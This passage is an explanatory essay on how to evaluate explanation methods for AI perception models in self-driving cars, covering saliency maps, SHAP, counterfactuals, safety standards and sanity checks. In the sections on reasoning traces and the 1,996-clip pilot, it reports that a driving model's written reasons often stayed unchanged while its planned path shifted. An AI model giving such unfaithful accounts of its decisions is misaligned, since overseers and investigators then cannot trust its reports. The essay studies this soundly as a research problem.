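# Evaluating explanations of AI perception in safety-critical systems, and what they can show about safety, transparency and fairness

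## What an explanation of a perception system is

A perception model turns raw sensor data into a description of the surroundings that other software, or a person, can act on. It may outline a suspected lesion in a hospital scan, or find people, cars and signs in a vehicle's camera images. Most perception models today are deep neural networks, which learn millions of numerical parameters from labelled examples. Nobody can tell by reading these parameters why a particular image led to a particular output. Explainable AI (XAI) research tries to supply these reasons. An explanation method is any procedure that gives an account of why a model produced an output, or how the model behaves in general.

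Self-driving software usually has three parts, which *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) calls perception, planning and prediction, and control. In a car with one forward-facing camera and a pedestrian detector, the detector outputs rectangular boxes around the pedestrians it detects in every frame, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. The planner uses these boxes to choose the car's path, and the controller steers and brakes to follow it. The planner never receives the image, so it cannot respond to a pedestrian without a box. One real example is SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system whose developers documented it in *Ergo, SMIRK is safe*. Their log of known errors records a relatively high number of mistakes on children, mainly far from the car, where a child fills only a few pixels.

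According to *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020), most detectors internally produce a large number of proposals, each with box corner coordinates, a probability for every object class and often an "objectness" score (the probability that the box contains any object at all). A filtering step then drops the weak and duplicate proposals. The question "Why this detection?" therefore combines several questions, such as why the detector output a person and not a post, or why it put the box here and not half a metre to the left.

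In one example frame, a woman is walking over a zebra crossing and a parked van hides part of her legs. The detector outputs a box around her with a confidence of 0.91. The table gives invented but typical results from five kinds of explanation.

| Kind of explanation | What it would give for this detection |
|---|---|
| Saliency map | The camera image with a colour overlay, red over the woman's head and shoulders, fainter over the stripes |
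| Feature ranking (SHAP) | A signed list: close to the car +0.25, partly hidden −0.15 |
| Counterfactual | An edited image in which the van hides her up to the chest and the box disappears |
| Concept score | A number for each named concept, such as "legs" 0.6 and "stripes" 0.3 |
| Reasoning trace | A sentence: "A person is on the crossing, so the car should yield." |

### How a saliency map comes about

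A saliency map is an image overlay that shows the supposed importance of each pixel or region to a network's output. It is the image version of attribution, which assigns importance scores to input features. The two main methods compute the map either from the network's internals or by covering parts of the image and observing how the output changes.

Grad-CAM belongs to the internal kind. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, start from the network's feature maps, which are grids of numbers recording how strongly each learned filter responds at each location. The steps are these:

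1. Run the image through the network and keep the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer.
2. Take the score $y$ for the class "pedestrian" and compute its gradient for every cell of every map, that is, how much the score would rise if the cell's value rose slightly.
3. Average the gradients over each map. This gives one weight per map, $\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \partial y / \partial A^k_{ij}$, where $Z$ is the number of cells.
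4. Add the maps together, each multiplied by its weight, set negative values to zero, and stretch the result over the image: $L = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\right)$.

Grad-CAM takes little computation, only one forward pass through the network and part of a backward pass, but its map is coarse. For VGG, a standard image classifier, the map has 14 by 14 cells, so 196 numbers cover the whole picture. Grad-CAM is also poorly suited to detectors. When Petsiuk and colleagues applied it to YOLOv3, a widely used detector, the map highlighted all objects of similar categories instead of only the one they had asked about. With two people on the crossing, an engineer who wants to know about the woman would get a map that highlights both people.

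Masking methods need no access to the model's internals. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced the idea for image classifiers in *RISE*. Their method covers random parts of the image, runs the classifier on each covered version, and adds up the masks, each weighted by the score the classifier gave that version. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) interprets a pixel's score, apart from some smoothing, as the average output over the masks that left that pixel visible.

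A detector complicates this because it produces a new set of boxes for each covered image, and one of them has to be matched to the original. D-RISE, the 2020 extension of the method to detectors, compares every new proposal with the original box and keeps the best match. It calculates similarity by multiplying the overlap of the two boxes (their shared area divided by their combined area), the similarity of their class probabilities, and the new proposal's objectness. If one mask covers the woman's legs and the best match scores 0.7, 0.9 and 0.8 on these, the mask gets a weight of about 0.50. If another mask covers her head and the best match scores 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3, the weight is only 0.09. After thousands of masks, the head stands out on the map because the detection survived mostly when the head was visible. Since the three numbers are multiplied, a low value for any one of them lowers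 the weight, so the map reflects the box's position as well as its label. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) notes that plain RISE and LIME, another perturbation method, can be adapted to detectors but cover only the label.

With 5,000 masks per image, D-RISE took about 70 seconds for YOLOv3 and 170 seconds for the slower Faster R-CNN on a data-centre graphics card, so engineers can use it during development but not in a moving car. Its map is also an estimate from a random sample of masks. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey, credits RISE with smooth, noise-free maps, but Petsiuk and colleagues got speckles when they used finer masks, which need a larger sample. Unlike gradient methods, though, D-RISE can start from any box, including one that the detector failed to output, which is a real advantage for safety work. An engineer can draw a box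 around a missed pedestrian and see which parts of the image still supported detecting her.

### Rankings, counterfactuals, concepts and text

SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) treats the features as the players and the prediction as the payoff. The base value $\phi_0$, which is the model's average prediction, and the feature contributions $\phi_i$ must add up exactly to the prediction: $f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i$.

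Suppose a model's average predicted chance of detecting a pedestrian is 0.60. The prediction is 0.80 given only that she is close, 0.40 given only that she is partly hidden, and 0.70 given both. Adding "close" first gives it +0.20 and leaves −0.10 for "hidden". Adding "hidden" first gives it −0.20 and leaves +0.30 for "close". SHAP averages each feature's contributions over all the orders, which gives +0.25 for "close" and −0.15 for "hidden". Together they add up to 0.10, the difference between the average and the prediction given both features. The number of combinations doubles with each further feature, so in practice the software approximates these values.

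The features may be patches of the image or, as in the example, facts about the scene. Ponn, Kröger and Diermeyer (2020), in *Identification and Explanation of Challenging Conditions for Camera-Based Object Detection*, used facts about the scene. They ran three detectors on street images from Boston and Singapore and recorded which objects each one found. They then trained a random forest, a much simpler kind of model, to predict success or failure from properties of each object, such as its distance from the car, and used SHAP to rank how much those properties mattered to the forest. This is a sensible way to find hard test conditions, but the ranking explains the forest. It applies to the detectors only as far as the forest predicts their successes and failures well, and the fact that SHAP values sum to the forest's output does not make those predictions more accurate.

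A counterfactual is an altered input that changes the output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) presents it as a minimal amount of information capable of altering a decision, which a person can use without understanding the model. For driving, the question in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (2021) is roughly how the scene would have to differ for the vehicle to keep going instead of stopping. In an example from *SAFE* (2023), fading out the vehicle ahead flips the driving model's decision from "Stop" to "Go". The paper takes this as a sign that the model learned to use relevant features, which is a bit generous. The method uses a saliency map to choose what to alter, and the flip shows only that removing the vehicle was enough to change the decision. An irrelevant change elsewhere might have changed it too.

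Requiring a "minimal" change creates a deeper difficulty, because the smallest change that flips an image classifier's output may be faint pixel noise. This is known as an adversarial perturbation, and the 2017 paper itself calls it a counterfactual by another name. An engineer would learn almost nothing from it. Later methods therefore allow only realistic changes, and *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) also steers the changes away from spurious features. This makes the edited images look better, but if the detector does depend on something spurious, such as the stripes on the road, a method that avoids altering stripes will have trouble revealing it.

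Concept scores are numbers assigned to concepts that people have names for. One way to get them is to collect example images of "stripes", find the pattern of internal activity that distinguishes them from other images, and measure how the pedestrian score changes as that pattern gets stronger. Another is to train a concept layer, whose units represent named concepts, and compute the decision from those units. A reasoning trace is text in which a model states reasons for its action. It is the easiest of the five to read, but tests are needed to determine how accurately it describes the computation behind the action.

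### One output or the whole model

All five entries in the table concern one box in one frame. XAI researchers call such explanations local, and explanations of the whole model global. Kuznietsov and colleagues add a middle level, the cohort, such as all frames taken at night. A safety engineer usually cares about the global level, since the car will process frames that nobody has looked at.

Local explanations can be combined. Petsiuk and colleagues cropped the saliency maps for every detection of a category, resized them and averaged them. For people, the upper body mattered most. For sinks, some of the important area was above the box, because the tap is nearly always there and the annotators had not counted it as part of the sink. Averaging can reveal a pattern that would look like a quirk in any single map, but it can also hide a rare one. If a detector relied on stripes in two frames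 out of a hundred, its average map would still look normal.

Explanations also differ in where they come from. Post hoc methods such as Grad-CAM, D-RISE and SHAP produce explanations for a model that was not built to supply them. Other models are designed so that their structure shows the reasons for their outputs. Kuznietsov and colleagues describe a pedestrian detector by Feifel and others that learns a set of prototypes engineers can inspect, and they regard such designs as generally more trustworthy. But in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that still needs proof. Their example is attention, a mechanism in language models that assigns visible weights to words. Researchers first took these weights as built-in explanations, but later work cast doubt on whether they reflected the models' reasoning.

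### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model actually used, and plausibility is the degree to which it looks right to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg insist on separating the two because an explanation can have either one without the other. For example, if developers train a separate component on written explanations from people, it will produce similar sentences, but nothing in that training ties them to the model's decision. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), which covers models that combine images and language, quotes a similar warning that a sound argument for the right answer doesn't necessarily describe how the model reached it.

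In the example of the woman on the crossing, suppose that nearly every pedestrian in the training images was on a zebra crossing, and that the detector came to rely on the stripes. The stripes are then a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the model should rely on. An engineer computes a saliency map, sees that the red area covers the woman, and approves the detector. Later, a man steps out between parked cars, where there are no stripes, and the detector outputs no box. The map was plausible but unfaithful. A faithful map would have highlighted the stripes on the road, though the engineer might well have blamed the explanation method for the odd result.

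This can happen even with Grad-CAM, a popular method, because step 3 above gives each feature map a single weight for its entire area, although later layers may use one part of the map and ignore another. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) demonstrates the error with a VGG-type classifier. The connections from the lower part of its last feature maps were permanently set to zero, so the bottom 24% of the image could not affect the output. The correct label was still among the classifier's top five guesses 87% of the time. Grad-CAM nevertheless highlighted areas in that part of the image. Similarly, in the pedestrian detector, a filter that responds to upright shapes would colour the woman red whether or not the later layers used its response to her.

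This result shows that a red area on a Grad-CAM map does not prove that the network used that part of the image, but it does not show that most Grad-CAM maps are wrong. The network tested was a deliberately impaired classifier, and the mathematical proof covers only a simple network before training. The paper also exempts HiResCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that does not use a single weight per feature map.

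### What people hope for, and why there is no answer key

People want explanations of perception models mainly for safety, fairness and transparency. Developers who can find out why a detector missed someone can repair it, and may offer the analysis as evidence under the safety standards for road vehicles. On fairness, Kuznietsov and colleagues cite work by Li and others which found that detectors were more likely to miss children and people with darker skin, and they consider traceable decisions essential for a maker to show that its system does not discriminate. Transparency serves outsiders, such as a regulator who must approve the car or a court that must assign blame after a crash. Kuznietsov and colleagues conclude that XAI is an essential tool for all three purposes, but they concede that an explanation may not reflect the causal chain behind an output, and that importance scores are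 not causes. An unfaithful explanation would lead the developer to repair the wrong thing and give the court a false account of the accident.

Engineers grade a detector by having annotators draw the correct boxes by hand and a program count the matches. No one can grade explanations this way, because an annotator who outlines the woman records what the detector should have used, not what it did use. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation would not need one. Grading against human labels tends to reward plausibility, and no such labels exist where explanations are most useful, as when the detector reports a pedestrian on an empty crossing and there is no pedestrian to outline.

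The "importance" of a feature has no fixed meaning until we specify what the feature is compared with. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that which of two conflicting methods is correct is usually an ill-posed question. For example, the stripes may be very important compared with plain asphalt, but the answer may differ if they are compared with a black rectangle, and both answers could be correct.

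When a model's true reasons are unknown, researchers can't check an explanation against them, but they can test the explanation method on a model built so that its reasons are known. Taimeskhanov and colleagues did this with a model that could not use part of the image. Such tests are good at showing where a method is unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail one eventually, because an explanation simplifies the model and must lose something on some inputs. They suggest asking instead whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task and range of inputs. For the pedestrian detector, the maps might be faithful enough to reveal a reliance on crossings in daylight frames, but that would not establish how faithful they are at night.

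## Stating the purpose and the evidence it requires

An evaluation should begin with a written purpose, because how faithful a saliency map needs to be depends on what someone will do with it. A testable purpose names the person who will use the explanation, the decision they must make, the time they have, and the harm that follows if the explanation misleads them. It also includes a pass mark, set before anyone has seen the results. "Building trust in the detector" is not a testable purpose, because no test result could show that the explanation had failed.

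Aviation guidance already contains most of this. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's concept paper on machine learning defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information on how a system produces its results, "with the appropriate level of detail and with appropriate timing". A company seeking approval should list everyone besides the end users who needs explanations, with their roles, responsibilities and expected expertise, and describe what each needs. The harm is worth adding to that list because it determines how strict the pass mark has to be.

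### Three purposes for one detector

Suppose the pedestrian detector from the earlier example relies on the stripes of zebra crossings. Three people might want an explanation of its errors. The times and pass marks below are only examples, and a real team would have to justify its own.

| | Developer looking for shortcuts | Safety driver | Crash investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to retrain the detector with more pedestrians away from crossings | Whether to brake or steer now | Which fault led to the missed pedestrian, and whether other cars share it |
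| Time | A day | About a second | Weeks |
| Harm if misled | The shortcut goes onto the road, or the team repairs the wrong thing | A late takeover, or a needless emergency stop | The fleet keeps driving with the fault |
| Possible pass mark | Developers recognise 9 in 10 detectors with a planted shortcut and wrongly accuse at most 1 in 10 without one | Drivers intervene in time more often than without the display, and make no more needless interventions | Investigators name the right cause in 9 of 10 staged failures |

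The developer has time to use a slow method. At 70 seconds per image, D-RISE would process 500 frames in just under ten hours, so she could run it overnight. But the maps would give her only part of the explanation she needs. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2026) distinguishes explanations of how a model used the features of an input from explanations that also cover how the model was derived from its training data. Red stripes on a saliency map show her which part of the image mattered. To repair the fault, she also has to search the training data and find that nearly every pedestrian in it was on a crossing.

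The safety driver sits in a test car and takes over when it makes a mistake. At 50 km/h the car covers about 14 metres every second, and even an explanation map that appeared instantly would take his eyes off the road. A plain display of the detector's boxes would probably help him more, since he could see that the detector has drawn no box around the woman on the crossing. Similarly, EASA's explainability objectives include indicating how confident the system is in its output and monitoring whether its inputs are still within the conditions its engineers designed it for. Neither measure gives a reason for an output. Writing down the purpose first can therefore show that someone needs a warning rather than an explanation.

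The investigator has plenty of time but depends on what the car recorded. EASA expects the applicant to provide the means to record and later retrieve the operational data needed to explain the system's behaviour. Without the camera frames and the exact version of the detector, nobody can compute a saliency map for the crash. EASA also notes that an official safety investigation aims to prevent future accidents, not to establish individual responsibility, so a court that has to assign blame would need its own purpose statement.

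For forensic and compliance uses, Sheh and Monteath require an "introspective" explanation, meaning one that comes from the same process that produced the decision. They accept a merely plausible explanation when a service robot explains an odd detour to a customer. Taken literally, the forensic requirement would rule out most explanation methods for neural networks but allow an unreadable printout of all the weights. A more workable rule would be to treat a post hoc explanation as a hypothesis, which the investigator tests by altering the recorded frame and rerunning the same detector.

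### Five roles in a driving system

Kuznietsov and colleagues searched three databases in September 2023 and identified 84 papers on XAI for safe or trustworthy driving. They sorted the methods into five roles.

| Role | How it works | Weakness the review reports |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable design | Engineers build the model so that its structure shows how inputs lead to outputs | Needs a lot of domain knowledge to build and AI expertise to analyse |
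| Surrogate model | A simpler model imitates the original and supplies the explanation | Gives no formal safety guarantee, and its attributions can be inconsistent or incorrect |
| Interpretable monitoring | An interpretable model checks the main model's output while the car is driving | May take too much computation, or miss unsafe actions if it is too simple |
| Auxiliary explanations | The model produces extra information as it runs, such as attention weights | Usually reveals too little to improve safety, and can look plausible while being wrong |
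| Interpretable validation | An interpretable algorithm controls other road users in tests to provoke failures | Takes too long to run after deployment |

The random forest that Ponn and colleagues trained to predict detection failures is a surrogate model suited to the developer. Monitoring could help the safety driver without giving him an explanation to read. Hacker and others, for example, built a monitor for traffic-sign recognition that computes a saliency map by masking and measures how far it is from a stored map for that type of sign. For monitoring, the map only needs to differ unusually from the stored one when the classifier is wrong, and engineers can test that by counting errors, without knowing how faithful the map is.

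There is less evidence for these benefits than some of the review's ratings suggest. Kuznietsov and colleagues credit monitoring with greatly improving "(perceived) safety", but none of the monitoring papers they found included a user study, and it's hard to see how else anyone would measure perceived safety. Three of the papers on interpretable designs did include a user study. The five roles follow how engineers build and use the methods, and none covers crash investigation. The safety standards follow the life of a product, so they are a better starting point for a crash investigator.

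### What the standards and aviation guidance require

When Kuznietsov and colleagues wrote their review, no road-vehicle standard explicitly covered AI that learns from data, and they could only point to a draft. That draft became ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually cited as ISO/PAS 8800 (PAS stands for Publicly Available Specification). It applies to AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds, and describes properties of AI systems that a manufacturer can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains. The first edition, from December 2024, is still current, but ISO marked it "to be revised" on 10 February 2026. A team that builds its evidence around particular clauses should record the edition and expect some of those clauses to change.

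The document sets out ISO's model of how AI failures unfold under the heading "Cause-and-effect chain". *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) quotes the model: a triggering condition activates a fault or a "functional insufficiency", which results in an AI error that can spread through the system. For the pedestrian detector, the triggering condition might be a person stepping out where there is no crossing, the insufficiency might be the detector's reliance on stripes, and the AI error might be the missing box. According to the paper, later clauses require the safety analysis to identify these errors, faults and insufficiencies. An annex treats explainability as a safety-related property, and the listed analysis techniques include causal Bayesian networks and counterfactual analysis.

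Priyadershi and colleagues use the 2022 edition of ISO 21448, which covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. Kuznietsov and colleagues note that the standard requires quantitative acceptance criteria or validation targets for each hazard but doesn't define them for AI. Priyadershi and colleagues also read it to mean that manufacturers should list triggering conditions and separate known from unknown ones. They also cite the 2021 version of AMLAS, University of York guidance that covers six stages for a machine-learning component, from defining the scope to operation on the road. These documents state required outcomes and leave the choice of explanation method to the manufacturer.

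EASA's guidance separates explanations by who needs them. Developers, certifiers and accident investigators want detailed insight into a system's inner workings, while pilots and air traffic controllers want information that fits the operation. For the first group, explanations should at least strengthen the link between input and output, help detect remaining bias, and support the claim that the system has no unintended behaviour. EASA includes saliency maps among its suggested methods, but only as examples. It also considers explainability impractical without "learning assurance", its term for systematic evidence that engineers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process. An applicant therefore can't use saliency maps to make up for missing performance tests. None of the nine objectives for development and investigation sets a minimum for faithfulness, however, so applicants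 still have to choose and defend their own.

This guidance is changing too. Issue 02 of the concept paper, which Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* dates to 6 March 2024, covers assistance to humans and human-AI teaming, with models that stop learning before approval. EASA (2026) has since proposed an Issue 03 that adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, with comments due by 12 August 2026. The formal rules are being developed separately. The Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) dates the publication of EASA's proposed specifications for trustworthy AI to 10 November 2025. EASA describes them as a response to the EU AI Act.

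### Scoring methods by the type of evidence they produce

A ranked list of features can't fill a gap where the safety analysis needs a chain of causes, however accurate the list is. This is the starting point for Priyadershi and colleagues, who all work at NVIDIA. They derived 19 criteria from AMLAS, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, and spread them over seven lifecycle stages:

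- hazard identification (4 criteria)
- safety requirements (2)
- data management (3)
- model development (1)
- verification (2)
- runtime monitoring (3)
- incident investigation (4)

They then scored six classes of method against every criterion. Four count as non-causal (SHAP, Grad-CAM, counterfactuals and reasoning traces) and two as causal (causal tracing and structural causal models). A structural causal model combines a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects with equations for how each effect depends on its causes.

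For each criterion, a method gets an S if its type of output satisfies the criterion, a P if it partially does, and an F if it fails. The first hazard criterion requires a directed causal path from an input condition to hazardous behaviour. A structural causal model gets an S because it consists of directed causal links. A counterfactual gets a P because it implies one path at a time without guaranteeing the path's direction, and SHAP gets an F because its output is a list with no causal direction. The other three hazard criteria are a quantified effect size, control of confounding (ruling out that a hidden common cause produced the apparent effect), and an enumeration of triggering conditions.

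An S is worth 2 points, a P is worth 1 and an F is worth 0, so the maximum for four criteria is 8. The gap at a stage is the best causal score minus the best non-causal score, divided by the maximum. At hazard identification the structural causal model scores 8 and the best non-causal method, the counterfactual, scores 3:

$$\Delta = \frac{8 - 3}{8} = 62.5\%$$

Priyadershi and colleagues call a stage "causal-necessary" if the gap is at least 30%. Data management and incident investigation also qualify, each with a gap of 50%. The gap is zero or negative at the other four stages. Over all 19 criteria, the structural causal model gets 16 S, 3 P and no F, SHAP gets 4 S, 6 P and 9 F, and Grad-CAM gets 2 S, 3 P and 14 F.

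The 62.5% is a share of rubric points, so it doesn't mean that causal methods find 62.5% more hazards. A causal diagram would get full marks for having arrows even if every arrow were wrong. Priyadershi and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they scored the methods themselves. They plan to repeat the exercise with outside raters. Their robustness check lowers a single mark by one step, for example from S to P, and none of the three verdicts changes. But some marks depend on the same interpretation of a standard, so a different reading may change several together, and the check doesn't cover that. For hazard identification, the criteria for effect size and confounding control are inferred from the clauses rather than taken directly from their wording.

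### The pilot on 1,996 driving clips

Priyadershi and colleagues also ran three of the six methods on a model that produces a planned path and a short written reason for it. They disturbed 1,996 real driving clips in seven ways: brightness, darkness, Gaussian noise, fog, motion blur, rain and sensor occlusion. They applied each disturbance at several severities, which gave 79,840 rows of data, including the clean clips. They mainly measured how far the planned path moved.

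SHAP returned a list, the structural causal model returned a diagram and the reasoning traces were text, as predicted in the rubric. This outcome was almost certain, and the paper calls it a sanity check. The more interesting results, on the quality of the contents, were mostly weak.

At the strict significance level of 0.01, the causal diagram connected only brightness, darkness and noise to changes in the path in all ten random splits of the data. Fog also appeared at 0.05, but motion blur, rain and sensor occlusion were still missing at 0.10. Yet a simple comparison of clean and disturbed clips showed an effect for all seven disturbances. Priyadershi and colleagues attribute the omissions to the statistical test that decides which arrows to draw. The three disturbances still missing at 0.10 had smaller effects, and at least 92% of the values in their data columns were zeros.

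A program that tried to diagnose the cause from signals further down the system was right 30.4% of the time, while always guessing the most common cause would have been right 30.8% of the time. An investigator has the same task after a crash, when only the symptoms are visible. The pilot therefore gives no reason to expect that a team could meet the investigator's pass mark just by switching to causal methods.

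The non-causal methods were also inconsistent. The model that SHAP explained accounted for only about 12% of the variation in path changes. In "silent failures", where the endpoint of the path moved by more than a metre but the written reason stayed the same, SHAP ranked the true disturbance among its top five features in 52.9% of the matched cases. During one slow approach to a stop signal, a brightness change moved the path by 32 metres. SHAP ranked brightness eighth, and the causal model's anomaly signal identified a symptom rather than its cause. Among the quarter of disturbed rows with the largest path changes, the reasoning traces changed in only 48.4%. These results come from one model and one dataset, and the results for a pedestrian detector might be quite different.

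Priyadershi and colleagues applied disturbances to clean clips and recorded how the path changed. This is an experiment, so the difference it measures is an effect of changing the images. They understate this when they describe the comparison as a correlational screen that can serve as a proxy for causal evidence. The comparison doesn't show the steps between the disturbance and the change in the path, but it identified which disturbances matter better than the fitted causal model did.

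### Causes of the output and causes in the world

The rubric uses Judea Pearl's account of causation, which arranges questions on a ladder. The lowest rung is association, such as how often the detector fails in frames that show rain. The middle rung is intervention, such as what would happen if someone made it rain. The top rung is counterfactual, such as whether the detector would have found this woman if it had not been raining. Data about associations alone cannot answer questions on the higher rungs. Priyadershi and colleagues put SHAP on the lowest rung and say the limitation is in the mathematics. They also say they chose to read "causal" in the standards in Pearl's interventional sense, and that other readings would produce criteria more neutral between methods.

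How to classify SHAP depends on how the software fills in values for the features it leaves out. Suppose a model is told whether a frame is rainy and whether it is dark, but uses only darkness. It predicts a detection score of 0.9 for bright frames and 0.5 for dark ones. Half of all frames are rainy, and 80% of rainy frames are dark, compared with 20% of dry ones, so the average prediction is 0.70. An engineer wants to explain the 0.5 for a dark, rainy frame.

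One version of SHAP draws values for darkness only from frames where it rained. Knowing only that it rained then lowers the expected prediction to 0.58. Averaging over both orders of adding the inputs gives rain −0.06 and darkness −0.14, although the model does not use rain. Another version sets the rain input to "yes" and draws darkness from all frames. The expected prediction stays at 0.70, so rain gets 0 and darkness gets the full −0.20. This version intervenes on the model's inputs, as do forms of SHAP described by Janzing and colleagues (2020) and Heskes and colleagues (2020). It is therefore too strong to say that all SHAP is associational, since this version reaches intervention, the middle rung of Pearl's ladder, though only for questions about the model.

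On the street, real rain can darken the scene, so it may well cause missed pedestrians even though the model doesn't use the rain input. Or rain and darkness may both be common on winter evenings, in which case stopping the rain would change little. Setting the rain input to "yes" can't separate these possibilities because it changes neither the weather nor the camera image.

The choice of reading also affects the rubric's largest gap. A reviewer who accepts effects on the model's output as sufficient could give the intervening version of SHAP full marks for effect size. She could also give it full marks for confounding control, since a hidden common cause can't influence an input that the software sets itself. SHAP would still get 0 for the directed chain, so it would score 4 to 6 points out of 8, depending on its mark for enumerating triggering conditions. The gap would shrink from 62.5%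 to between 25% and 50%. With a gap of 25%, hazard identification would no longer count as causal-necessary.

EASA's concept paper uses "causal" in this narrower sense when it lists establishing "causal relationships between the input and the output of the model" among the reasons for explainability. The paper is not one of the four documents behind the rubric, but it shows that the narrower reading is natural in safety guidance. The wider reading fits ISO/PAS 8800 better, because the chain it describes starts with a condition outside the model and continues to the rest of the system. A list of scores can't represent that whole chain, so the rubric seems right on this point.

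The crash investigator can avoid much of the dispute by dividing the chain into three questions. The first is whether something in the street, such as low sun, changed the camera image, which she could answer with the recorded frames and a reconstruction of the scene. The second is what in the image made the detector miss the woman. Masking or interventional SHAP can help answer this, followed by reruns on edited frames. The third is whether the car would have braked in time if the detector had detected her, which requires a simulation of the planner and the brakes.

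## Testing explanations where the right answer is known

A crash investigator can test masking or SHAP before relying on it by trying it on a model whose behaviour was fixed in advance. Researchers make such models in two ways. They replace a trained network's learned weights with random numbers, which should change a faithful explanation, or they train a network to rely on a shortcut they have chosen, which a faithful explanation should reveal.

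### Randomising the model or its labels

An edge detector is a simple filter that traces the outlines in any picture, with no neural network involved. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, noticed that its output looks strikingly like some saliency maps. An engineer who approves a map because it neatly outlines a pedestrian might therefore be approving something that has little to do with her detector. Their first test randomises the model's parameters:

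1. Compute the saliency map of an image for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random values, and compute the map for the same image again.
3. Do the same with the next layer down, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original, for example by comparing how the two maps rank the pixels.

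If the map hardly changes, the method fails, because it gives the same explanation for a trained network and a useless one.

In the other test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7, and trained a new network until it matched more than 95% of the shuffled labels. It could do this only by memorising, and on new images it did no better than guessing. They compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a method produces the same maps for both networks, those maps can't explain anything about the relationship between images and labels.

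| Method | How it computes the map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How much the class score would change if each pixel changed slightly | Passed |
| Grad-CAM | Weighted sum of the last feature maps | Passed |
| Guided Backprop | The gradient, but with negative values set to zero on the way back through the network | Failed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | The Grad-CAM map multiplied by the Guided Backprop map | Failed |
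| Gradient × input | Each pixel's gradient multiplied by the pixel's value | Mixed |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients added up between a baseline image, such as a black one, and the real image, then multiplied by the difference between the two | Mixed |

The mixed results arose because visual inspection and numerical comparison of the maps disagreed. After several blocks of layers had been randomized, the outline of a bird was still visible in the Integrated Gradients map, but the signs of the scores no longer matched the original. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, trace the persistent outline to multiplication by the input, which copies the picture's structure into the map whatever the weights are. They also found that the conclusions for images do not transfer directly to text.

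Grad-CAM passed the test, but on one of the similarity measures, for a large image classifier, its maps stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also found that Grad-CAM highlighted a part of the image that the network could not use. Passing the test shows that a map depends on the weights somehow, but not that it depends on them in the right way.

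Both tests can be run on detectors as well as classifiers, as *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) shows with several pre-trained models.

### What a pass or a failure proves

The 2018 results led some researchers to discard Guided Backprop and similar methods. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of images may have caused the failures. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object on an empty background. Even an untrained network may respond mostly to the digit, so a good method could produce nearly the same map for the trained and untrained networks.

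Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks for which the correct maps had to differ between the trained and untrained networks. In one, every image combined two pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backprop highlighted just the espresso for the trained network and both pictures for the untrained one, so it passed, as did the plain gradient. They concluded that the test may be too weak to distinguish between the many existing methods. Their evidence is mostly example maps from small tasks, but it matters for driving because a street scene with several people and objects is more like the paired pictures than a single digit. A team testing a pedestrian detector should therefore choose crowded frames.

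Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two explanations for conflicting test results. Guided Backprop did badly in the randomisation test but beat three gradient-based methods in a removal test, which hides the regions a map ranks highest and records how the output changes.

One problem is that noise scores well, because the test favors maps that become dissimilar, and two maps of random noise are about as dissimilar as maps can be. Gradients in deep networks behave rather like noise, so gradient-based methods get an advantage unrelated to faithfulness.

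The other is that randomising from the top leaves much of the network working. If the lower layers filter out the grass in a picture, random layers above them can't respond to it either, so a faithful map should leave the grass blank both before and after randomisation. Strong signals also tend to stay dominant. Suppose every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in another group of the same size. By Binder and colleagues' theorem, the chance that the weaker group contributes more to the next unit after randomisation is about 3%. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of such a network, its output scores still correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map would not be expected to change completely.

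Binder and colleagues accept that an explanation should depend on the model, but they recommend using the test only to decide whether randomisation changes the map, not to rank the methods that pass. This seems right, because a developer who picked the method whose map changed most might well end up with the noisiest one.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test. One version averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image, to remove the advantage of noisy methods, and randomises from the bottom layer up. The other compares the complexity of the map before and after randomising the whole network:

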